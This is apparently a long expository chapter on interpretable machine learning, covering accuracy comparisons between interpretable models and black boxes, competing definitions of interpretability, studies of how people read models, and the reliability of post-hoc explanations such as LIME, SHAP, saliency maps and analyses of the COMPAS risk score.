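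In 2018 the company, by then called FICO, held a competition that invited researchers to build a black box for credit data and explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead. In a 2019 article about the competition, she and Joanna Radin asked why people use black boxes when they don't need to. According to Rudin, later experiments on newer FICO data also showed no trade-off.

These results all come from one industry, where specialists have spent decades turning credit histories into meaningful features. Rudin limits her claim to data with such features, so credit data is a favourable case. Broader comparisons are needed to find out how often data meets this condition.

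### Sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest recent comparisons. It tested nine methods for predicting numbers on 137 datasets and seven methods for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on 79. Its total of sixteen methods counts four twice because they appear in both groups.

In the numerical tasks, accuracy depended heavily on the form of the model. EBM did best, followed closely by symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. Ordinary linear models were among the weakest, especially when the relationships weren't linear. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBM had a slight lead, and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking, and they couldn't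 use a dataset's characteristics to predict which method would do best.

Symbolic regression became less accurate relative to the other methods as the datasets grew. Billa and colleagues checked whether it had run out of time, and concluded that its strict preference for short formulas was the more likely cause. We would expect this from the split into approximation and estimation error, because a short formula is less likely to fit noise in a small dataset but leaves out detail that a large one could support.

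The comparison between trees shows that a lower training loss doesn't guarantee better predictions. GOSDT, which looks for the sparsest tree, produced much smaller trees than the ordinary greedy method, but they predicted slightly worse on test data. GOSDT also took about 100 times as long to train.

The comparison included no black boxes, so it didn't measure the accuracy gap between them and interpretable models. It also counted an EBM as interpretable however many curves and heat maps the model had, so the winning model wasn't always one that a person could read in full.

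### Datasets on which simple models trail

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) does include black boxes. The table shows results for two interpretable methods and for XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up many decision trees. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its members that the model correctly identifies with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all classes, and a perfect model scores 1. The last column shows the gap between XGBoost and the better interpretable method.

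| Dataset | Examples | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Income | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam e-mail | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Forest type | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
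| Hand gestures | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

Logistic regression does very badly on the last three datasets, all of which have more than two classes. The decision tree closes most of the gap for cars and forests, and just over half of it for gestures, so comparing only linear models with black boxes would overstate how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability. This supports Rudin's criticism of Breiman, who she thinks had linear models and unoptimised trees in mind when he wrote about simplicity. She gives the example of age in predicting reoffending, where the risk falls and then levels off, a pattern that an additive model can follow but a straight line can't.

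Even so, gaps of 0.098 and 0.190 are large. The datasets with these gaps fit Rudin's distinction fairly well, because the type of forest on a piece of land and the phase of a gesture involve much less chance than whether a borrower will default. The forest data also has more than half a million examples, so a flexible model can learn detail with little risk of overfitting.

The accuracy gap could be smaller than the table suggests, because the table includes no EBM, optimised tree or scoring system, and an optimised model might do better than the trees it does include. The gap could also be larger for models that people can read. A decision tree with hundreds of leaves would be no easier to follow than many black boxes, and limiting the trees to ten leaves might make them less accurate.

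Elhadri and colleagues propose a network, XNNTab, that nearly matches XGBoost on the gesture data (0.634) and beats the decision tree on the forest data (0.878). It computes a set of internal features and adds them up with fixed weights. A separate algorithm then describes each feature with a short rule, such as "aged 20 or under and works fewer than 25 hours a week". Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, but the rules are post-hoc labels and often incomplete. This example covers only 43% of the people who strongly activate the feature. On the forest data, an average prediction uses 115 active features. XNNTab therefore recovers much of the accuracy, but nobody could check the model by hand.

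### Foundation models for tables

The black boxes have also improved. TabPFN, the pre-trained network that Jia and colleagues used to choose heat maps for an EBM, is a tabular foundation model. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) reports that the second version of TabPFN outperformed all previous methods on datasets with up to 10,000 examples. TabPFN 3 can use up to a million training rows.

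This weakens Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems and that the Rashomon effect explained why they couldn't. But a method can rank first by a very small margin, so the size of the improvement matters more than the ranking.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, measure what it costs to constrain part of such a model. They start from TabICL, another tabular foundation model, and replace its last stage. Their version, KernelICL, predicts with a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. A doctor can then see which past patients determined a prediction and how much each one counted. They tested it on 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes:

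| Model | Average accuracy | Share of past cases that effectively count |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, average of many runs | 83.33% | – |
| TabICL, retrained with an ordinary last stage | 82.91% | – |
| KernelICL, weights that fall with distance | 82.87% | 28.63% |
| KernelICL, number of neighbours tuned | 82.79% | 11.89% |
| KernelICL, five neighbours | 81.28% | 0.28% |

Compared with the ordinary last stage, the constraint barely lowers accuracy unless the result has to be short enough for someone to read. In a hospital with 10,000 past patients, 11.89% is about 1,200 people, far too many to look through. Cutting the number to five lowers accuracy by another 1.5 points, so predictions that a doctor could inspect are about two points less accurate than those of the best version of TabICL.

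Even then, the doctor can't see why the network considers those five patients similar. The doctor could see why with an ordinary nearest-neighbour method, which measures distance directly on the recorded features, but it is about five percentage points less accurate than KernelICL for a similar number of neighbours. On one diabetes dataset, with five neighbours each, Miftachov and colleagues got 75.3% accuracy from KernelICL and 68.8% from the ordinary method, a difference of only ten patients in a test set of 154.

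### Where a gap remains

For noisy tables with meaningful features, the gap between black boxes and good interpretable models is usually a few points at most, and sometimes too small to detect. The gap can reach ten to twenty points of macro F1 where the outcome involves little chance. None of these comparisons tests the newest foundation models against well-optimised sparse trees and additive models, so it is still unclear how far ahead the foundation models are. For text, it is also hard to separate the accuracy lost to Steerling's concept layer from the effects of differences in training.

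The loss of accuracy also depends on how small the model has to be. Rudin and colleagues accept that accuracy almost always falls as a model gets sparser, especially when the model is extremely small. They deny only that it falls with interpretability in general. Sparsity is one part of interpretability, and they usually include it in the definition for tabular data. A hospital that insists on a three-item score should therefore expect to lose some accuracy, even if a ten-item score would match a black box.

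A modeller can measure the accuracy gap on a given problem by testing both models on the same new cases. Suppose a hospital tests them on 1,000 patients and they disagree on 100, with the black box right about 55 of those and the interpretable model right about 45. The black box is ahead by one percentage point, but the standard error of that difference is also about one point. The hospital would need several thousand more test cases to be reasonably sure that the interpretable model was less accurate.

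## Checking that people understand the resulting model

A doctor may not understand a score even when a solver guarantees that it has ten features and whole-number points. Rudin and colleagues concede that a solution of their equation may not be interpretable enough to use, so the modeller has to test it on the people who will read it. Some critics go further and doubt that the definition tells modellers what to aim for.

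### Objections to the definition

Rudin's definition requires constraints that make a model easier to understand, but does not specify which ones do so. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complain that researchers often declare a class of models interpretable and then optimise within it, on the principle that "you'll know it when you see it". They ask how anyone could compare a model that has few features with one that has few prototypes. Rudin's answer is that the comparison depends on the domain. Modellers can therefore ask domain experts which constraints to use, but they still need to find out whether those constraints make the model easier to understand.

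Experiments can partly test whether people understand a model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey in which people answered questions about what a formula would output and how it would behave as one variable changed. The researchers used the answers to fit a measure of interpretability, which a solver can optimise. Such a measure may not apply to other readers or other kinds of model.

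Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, object that existing definitions, not just Rudin's, give no guidance on how to design an interpretable model. In their own definition, m is the model, h is the user's reasoning and τ translates the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if

h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every input x.

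A loan officer can run the model and put its output into words, or she can put the applicant's data into words and work out the decision herself. If the model is interpretable to her, she gets the same answer both ways.

Nobody can check people's understanding of a model on every possible input when there are many features. An image of 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues therefore recommend that models reduce the input to a few named concepts and combine these in simple steps that each use only a few. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations.

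This is more specific than "domain-specific constraints", but the recommendations fit into Rudin's equation as constraints, and her survey already lists similar ones. The new definition also doesn't account for the user's effort. Barbiero and colleagues accept that in principle it makes every function interpretable, including ones that few people could easily follow. Rudin's definition at least makes ease of understanding the goal.

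Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" covers several properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. An additive model with 40 curves is decomposable, but few people could simulate it. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for example whether it always reaches the same solution. Lipton also denies that any class of models is interpretable by nature, since a huge linear model or a very deep tree can be less transparent than a small neural network. Even a single weight can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

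Rudin's definition avoids part of this problem because it depends on which constraints a particular model meets. A field worker without a computer needs a model she can simulate, while an auditor may only need one he can examine piece by piece. But authors who call a model interpretable still have to say in what sense. In 2026, Billa and colleagues described interpretability as ill-defined and sorted their methods by Lipton's three properties.

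*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting it to what scientists already know. Rudin's definition covers both. Sparsity mainly helps people understand the structure, while fixing a coefficient's sign in advance mainly helps them connect the model to what they know. The modeller should test the two kinds of understanding separately, because a doctor may find a score easy to add up and still think it makes no medical sense.

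A longer model can also be easier to explain than a short one. Suppose a political poll reached too many graduates. An estimate that adjusts for education is more complicated than a plain average but easier to defend, since anyone who knows about the imbalance will ask why the average doesn't correct for it. This is a good reason not to equate interpretability with simplicity, and Rudin and colleagues don't. The pollster could add the constraint α(education) = 1, which would force the solver to include the adjustment.

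### The limit of seven items

The number of items people can hold in short-term memory is a poor guide to how many features a model should have, because someone with a printed score can add it up one line at a time. The sleep apnoea score has ten features, and physicians liked being able to work it out without a calculator. People who favour sparse models still often appeal to a memory limit. Barbiero and colleagues, for example, cite George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, which suggested that the limit is about seven items.

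Miller also counted in chunks, which are groups of details that a person treats as one item. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a reader's chunks depend on experience. A cardiologist may recognise four findings as one syndrome, where a student sees four separate facts.

Some features also take more effort to understand than others. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) used 144 plots of curves from additive models and had 57 people rate how mentally demanding they were. A simple formula based on the number of kinks (peaks and dips) in a curve could predict the ratings. A modeller could therefore penalise kinks as well as the number of curves. But these ratings don't show whether people read the plots correctly.

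### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability into levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is. The last column applies these levels to the sleep apnoea score.

| Level | Participants | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | None | Compute a stand-in for interpretability | Count the features |
| Human-grounded | Often laypeople | A simplified task | Ask volunteers to score invented patients |
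| Application-grounded | Domain experts | The real task or part of it | Test whether sleep doctors diagnose better with the score |

Papers on solvers mostly use the first level, for example by counting leaves or non-zero coefficients. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is good.

One human-grounded test is forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, such as whether the sleep apnoea score gives a particular patient enough points for a diagnosis. Another is counterfactual simulation, in which people say what would change the output, such as which extra symptom would take that patient over the threshold. Researchers can also ask people which of two explanations is better, but this measures preference more than understanding.

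Application-grounded tests show most directly whether a model improves decisions, but they are also the most expensive because they take up experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the model's explanations with those people give each other, since a doctor might learn just as much by asking a colleague.

### Simulating a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions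 were the same for almost all the apartments.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who were shown the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

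The researchers also tested whether people could catch a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing the coefficients on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Smaller corrections |
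| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller corrections without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people who were busy with the coefficients overlooked the odd combination of rooms. The third and fourth experiments support this, because the difference disappeared when people had already studied the apartment or received a warning. Alternatively, people who had just simulated the model correctly may have anchored on its inflated price. That can't be the whole explanation, since the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which had no simulation step.

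In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at simulating the model and at estimating ordinary prices. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data. Still, limiting the model to eight features, within Miller's range of five to nine, didn't make it easy to use.

The participants were laypeople using one kind of model, and doctors who use the same score every day might do better. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the coefficients and seeing where the model would fail, so transparency helped them find the model's weaknesses even though it hindered participants who were pricing one apartment after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the details until the user asks for them, flagging unusual cases, and asking users for their own estimate first.

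### Data scientists and additive models

People who build models can also misread them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists work with census data on income that contained planted faults. Six used an additive model built from boosted trees, and five used SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a black box's prediction among the features.

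The researchers created one fault by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made the predictions jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed a problem, and only one noticed that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing. On average they found 2.5 of the six issues but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One user of the additive model saw the jump at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

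These counts combine both tools. Kaur and colleagues also compared the two in a survey of 197 data scientists. Those using the additive model answered questions about the plots more accurately and with less mental effort.

About half the survey participants received charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features seemed the most important. They had less confidence in the model than people with the correct charts, and this scepticism was stronger among users of the additive model, which was easier to read, than among users of SHAP. But the participants with rearranged charts were not significantly less willing to deploy the model. Across all the groups, about two-thirds of participants rated it ready.

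### Trials with clinicians

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, tested a network that looks for early eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. The network scores small patches of the photograph separately and averages the scores. Training minimises

average loss + λ · (sum of the absolute patch scores),

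which pushes most of the scores towards zero, so a doctor can concentrate on the few patches that count. A deep network still computes each score, so the model is only partially interpretable.

Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, judged 60 photographs under each of three conditions: without help, with the network's prediction, and with the prediction plus boxes around up to 12 suspicious patches.

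| | No help | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the prediction. For mild disease, the boxes added about 14 correct judgements out of 120, but this could have been chance (p = 0.13). The gain in speed is better supported, but practice may explain part of it if the doctors always did the tasks in the same order.

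The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was right on 75% of them. On the 25% it got wrong, the boxes had no detectable effect on the doctors' accuracy. Each condition included only 15 such photographs, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A prototype network did less well. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, describes a study by Nicolson and colleagues in which ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. They worked alone, then with the network's predictions, and then with its explanations as well. The explanations made them more confident without significantly changing how much they relied on the network, and some clinicians did worse with them. The survey calls this the only such study of prototype networks with clinicians. The survey recommends testing separately whether a prototype affects the prediction,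 whether it means anything to experts, and whether it helps clinicians decide, because a prototype can pass one test and fail another.

### Deciding whether to trust a model

Rudin and colleagues would not count greater confidence in a model as a success in itself. Their second principle is that interpretable models don't necessarily create trust and can lead to distrust. Such models give people the information to decide whether they deserve trust. A doctor who stops using a score because it gives points for something irrelevant has benefited from being able to read it. Lipton similarly argues that if trust meant only confidence that a model performs well, good test results would be enough and nobody would need to understand the model.

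*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found that transparency strengthened both trust and distrust among kidney specialists and obstetricians. The clinicians became more confident in their diagnoses when they could check the system's evidence, but their trust fell sharply when they saw an illogical weight. They also withheld trust when a decision depended on factors missing from the system's data, such as physical signs that are hard to quantify.

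Asking people how much they trust a model is therefore a poor test of whether they understand it. A better test is how often they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Suppose a model's yes-or-no predictions are right for 80 of 100 patients. Doctors who always follow the model also get 80 right, however much they trust it. Doctors who follow 76 of the 80 correct predictions and overrule 10 of the 20 wrong ones get 86 right.

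### Revising the constraints with experts

If readers misunderstand a model or reject it, the modeller has to change the constraints and solve the problem again. The Rashomon set, which contains every model with a loss close to the best, gives the experts alternatives to compare. One round of revision could go as follows:

1. Find the near-best models and choose a few that differ clearly from each other.
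2. Ask the experts which ones they would refuse to use, and record their reasons.
3. Turn each reason into a constraint or a penalty.
4. Solve the problem again and check how much the loss has risen.
5. Test the new model on its intended readers and on data that nobody used to choose it.

Experts' reasons often translate directly into formulas:

| Reason for rejecting a model | New requirement |
|---|---|
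| The laboratory result takes two days to arrive | α(laboratory result) = 0 |
| Asthma can't make pneumonia less dangerous | λ(asthma) ≥ 0 |
| Weight means little without height | α(weight) ≤ α(height) |
| The curve for age has too many bumps | A penalty on the number of kinks |

A full list of the near-best models also shows roughly how much a new constraint would raise the training objective. If at least one model on the list meets the constraint, the objective rises by no more than the chosen margin. If none does, it rises by more than the margin, and the experts should know this before they insist on the constraint.

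Several tools help people compare the models. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) describes one that plots each near-best decision tree as a dot, positioned by two chosen features and coloured by performance. One of the plots compares 152 trees. The tool is for developers who want to know which trees still work when some data are missing, so a doctor would probably need help to use it. Jin also mentions TimberTrek, which displays near-best trees as a set of rings.

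*GAM Changer* (2021) presents a tool that lets people edit an additive model's curves directly. This is quicker than writing a constraint and solving the problem again, but the edited model may no longer be the best one that meets the experts' requirements. The hospital will also lose the correction when it next refits the model, unless someone has recorded the correction as a constraint.

*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) proposes matching equally accurate additive models to individual users, who may differ in how much detail they want. This could suit the analysts in the paper's example, who forecast bicycle rentals, but it would suit a bank less well because two loan officers with different models might give the same applicant different answers.

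The main risk in this procedure is that experts will choose whichever model confirms their beliefs. The data give them little reason to choose differently, since all the models on offer predict about equally well. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that equally accurate additive models can contradict each other, so two doctors with opposite views might each find a model that supports their view. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) warns that data scientists are likewise more inclined to accept an explanation that fits what they already believed.

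Experts may also reject a real discovery. The clinicians in the 2026 study learned from disagreeing with the system only when its reasoning was medically plausible, and dismissed other surprises as artefacts. An expert therefore needs a better reason to constrain a model than a feeling that the result looks wrong. The constraint on asthma has such a reason, because the pattern was real but came from better care. As Lipton explains, a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would give patients with asthma less of it, and the prediction would stop being true.

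Preferring the shortest model carries a different risk. Chang and colleagues found that additive models with very few features can miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. The modeller should compare error rates for different groups before letting experts remove a feature that seems unimportant overall.

To guard against confirmation bias, the modeller can ask experts to write down their expectations before seeing any models, and have a second group judge the same models independently. The modeller can also include a deliberately altered model, like the rearranged charts in the study by Kaur and colleagues. If the experts approve of the altered model too, their approval of the others is weak evidence.

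## Whether explanations of a black box match what it computes

People can fully understand a post-hoc explanation and still be wrong about the black box, because a separate method produced the explanation. Rudin argues that such explanations can never be completely faithful. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is meant to tell people, which differs between methods.

### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps work

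LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. If a bank's network refuses an applicant, LIME works as follows:

1. Create many artificial applicants by changing some of her features.
2. Run the network on each of them.
3. Give more weight to the artificial applicants who most resemble her.
4. Fit a short linear model to the network's outputs and report its coefficients.

SHAP takes the difference between her prediction and the average prediction, and divides it among the features. Let v(J) be the average output when the features in the set J have her values and the rest come from other applicants. With d features, the share of feature j is

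Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! · (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(J and j) − v(J) ],

where the sum covers every set J that leaves out j. This averages the effect of adding feature j over all the orders in which the features could be added.

Suppose the bank's model outputs 1 (refuse) if an applicant has both high debt and a missed payment, and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have high debt, a tenth have missed a payment, and the two are independent. The applicant in this case has high debt and has missed a payment.

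| Features set to her values | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| High debt | 0.10 |
| Missed payment | 0.50 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Debt raises the average by 0.05 if it comes first and by 0.50 if it comes second, so its share is 0.275. The missed payment gets 0.675 by the same method. The shares add up to 0.95, the gap between her output and the average.

A saliency map is a heat map over a picture. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much slightly brightening each pixel would change the network's score for a class. Other versions average many gradients or alter them to make the map look sharper.

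### Rudin's argument from fidelity

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would equal the black box, and the owner could use the explanation alone. Any other explanation must be wrong for some inputs. In her example, an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't know whether a particular explanation is correct. She concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

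The argument works against a second model meant to stand in for the whole black box, but many explanations describe only one aspect of the black box, and these can be exact. The shares of 0.275 and 0.675 are exactly right about how the average output changes, although nobody could reconstruct the bank's model from them. Another method, called anchors, searches for a rule such as "the model refuses nearly everyone with high debt and a missed payment". A rule with no exceptions is true of the black box even though it doesn't cover other applicants. Rudin herself recommends short explanations of this kind for her loan model, which has a long list of conditions.

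Anyone can read the condition in Rudin's loan model, but someone has to test the black box to check an anchor. If 3,000 randomly chosen applicants who fit the anchor's rule all get the same decision, the bank can be 95% confident that the rule fails for no more than about 0.1% of such applicants, but it can't rule out exceptions.

The bank can catch some of an explanation model's errors by running it alongside the black box on each applicant and withholding the explanation whenever their predictions differ. Being "wrong in 10% of cases" therefore doesn't show that an explanation model "cannot be trusted" unless users also can't tell which cases are wrong. This check can't detect an explanation model that computes the same prediction in a different way, which Rudin considers the more important problem.

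Agreement of 90% may also mean little. If the bank approves 90% of applicants, an explanation model that approves everyone agrees with the black box 90% of the time and explains none of the refusals. Agreement can also fall later. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that a small change in the population can expose a simplified model's weak spot. Suppose an explanation model makes 50 more mistakes than the original for every 100 self-employed applicants, and no more for anyone else. If the self-employed share of applicants rises from 2% to 12%, the overall gap in error rates grows from one percentage point to six.

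In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) argue more cautiously that people can't trust an explanation that differs from the black box "often enough", which leaves room for uses where a few errors are acceptable. They still infer that people can't trust the black box either, but this follows only if the explanation was the only reason to trust it. A hospital that has tested a network on thousands of new patients still has those results if the explanation turns out to be bad, though it has lost a way to find faults that the test data share with the training data.

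Rudin suggests calling these methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Those names would suit an explanation model that imitates the black box's outputs. They fit SHAP less well, because SHAP runs the black box on inputs that may not match any real applicant.

### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

Rudin's main example of a misleading explanation concerns COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 people that predicted whether COMPAS had rated them medium or high risk instead of low. The regression used race, sex, three age bands, the number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended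 within two years.

The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge and no prior or later offences, the regression gives a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For a black man with the same record, it gives 25.9%, which is 45% higher. With five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, a relative difference of only about 26%. ProPublica reported the 45% difference and wrote that the test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, reoffending, age and gender.

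Rudin objects that race can help a regression predict a score that doesn't use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so if the regression models either of them incorrectly, the coefficient on race can compensate for the error. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by criminologists, also concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased.

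In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) looked for such an error in how the regression treats age. The company's guide gives an equation for the violence score in which age has a fixed weight. If that equation were right, the lowest scores at each age would lie on a straight line, because they belong to people with no criminal history whose other answers add nothing to the score. Instead, the lowest scores formed a curve that was steepest for the youngest people.

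They estimate that the age part of the violence score falls by about 0.9 points between 18 and 24, and by about 1.1 between 25 and 45. ProPublica's analysis puts an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old in the same age band. If black defendants within a band are younger on average than white ones, the regression will attribute part of the effect of age to race.

Rudin and her co-authors then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to use criminal history, with and without race, to predict the remainder. The table shows the typical prediction error, in points of the raw score.

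| Method | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosting | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Including race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, but only by 2% to 3%, and Rudin and colleagues write that it does not improve accuracy. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race beyond race's links with age and criminal history.

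Their reconstruction of COMPAS is itself an explanation of a black box, and they accept that they can't verify it. They lacked the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and the 10 on substance abuse, and they expected both sets of items to be highly correlated with race. They also found surprisingly little connection between the scores and criminal history. The company replied that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. They found a somewhat clearer relationship when they repeated the analysis with arrests in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020).

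The company also called the equation in its guide an informal description and said that the guide was not the place to discuss how the company transforms variables. Rudin and her co-authors took this as a sign that age may indeed have a nonlinear effect. They added that practitioners or reporters might mistake the published equation for the exact calculation, as they themselves had.

The dispute over the regression doesn't affect ProPublica's other main finding, which came from counting. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. Rudin and her co-authors reply that a model using only age would be just as unfair by this measure.

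The case is weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than Rudin's use of it suggests, because ProPublica couldn't run COMPAS on inputs of its choice. Someone with access could change only a defendant's recorded race and see whether the score changed. The standard version of SHAP, described above, gives exactly zero to any feature the model doesn't use. Much of the problem here was therefore that COMPAS was secret. Even with access, SHAP wouldn't show whether a question about finding a job above the minimum wage was acting as a substitute for race.

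### Typing errors and the number of inputs

Rudin's argument about typing errors also depends on what COMPAS computes. The earlier estimate that 73% of forms contain at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, which assumes 130 inputs per form and a 1% error rate for each input.

The company, now called equivant, disputes the number of inputs. Its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 article by other critics, states that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the questionnaire's 137 items assess defendants' needs. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 items.

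| Inputs | Forms with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 130 | 73% |
| 26 | 23% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 3, as in the short rule list | 3% |

The figures of six and 26 may both be right. The equation for the violence score has five terms: two ages and three subscales. The subscales combine the answers to 26 questions. If equivant is counting terms like these, someone still has to enter the 26 answers, and 23% is the better estimate. The reply therefore lowers Rudin's error estimate by about two-thirds, but COMPAS would still have many more errors than a three-input rule.

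Rudin and her co-authors also wrote that a 1% error rate could put multiple wrong entries on almost every form with over 100 questions. But at that rate, about 40% of forms with 137 questions would have two or more. All these figures depend on an assumed error rate, and people who make one mistake on a form may be more likely to make another.

They list people with long criminal records and very low scores as possible evidence of errors in the scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges but was in the lowest of ten risk groups for violence. They can't say whether anyone miscalculated this score. Some of the mismatches could come from the data, since ProPublica linked scores to criminal records by name and date of birth and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases.

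### Saliency maps and random weights

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network's trained weights are replaced with random numbers. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and compared the new maps with the original. For a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation.

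*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed to explain the network because their maps did not depend on its weights or training data. Both methods alter the gradients on their way back through the network. Their maps can look convincing because they pick out the edges of objects, but a simple edge detector could do that without a trained network.

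This result no longer holds for many methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unaltered responded to random weights. For one of them, Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised. A correlation of 1 would mean that the maps ranked all the pixels in the same order. Researchers now routinely run the test on new methods. The maps in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) changed substantially when the weights were randomised.

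*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's own results depend on the pictures used. Each picture in the study contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and the network had to identify only one of them. A good map should highlight that object and ignore the other. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. Guided Backpropagation may have failed the earlier version partly because the photographs had one main object, so an edge detector and a good saliency map would highlight the same area.

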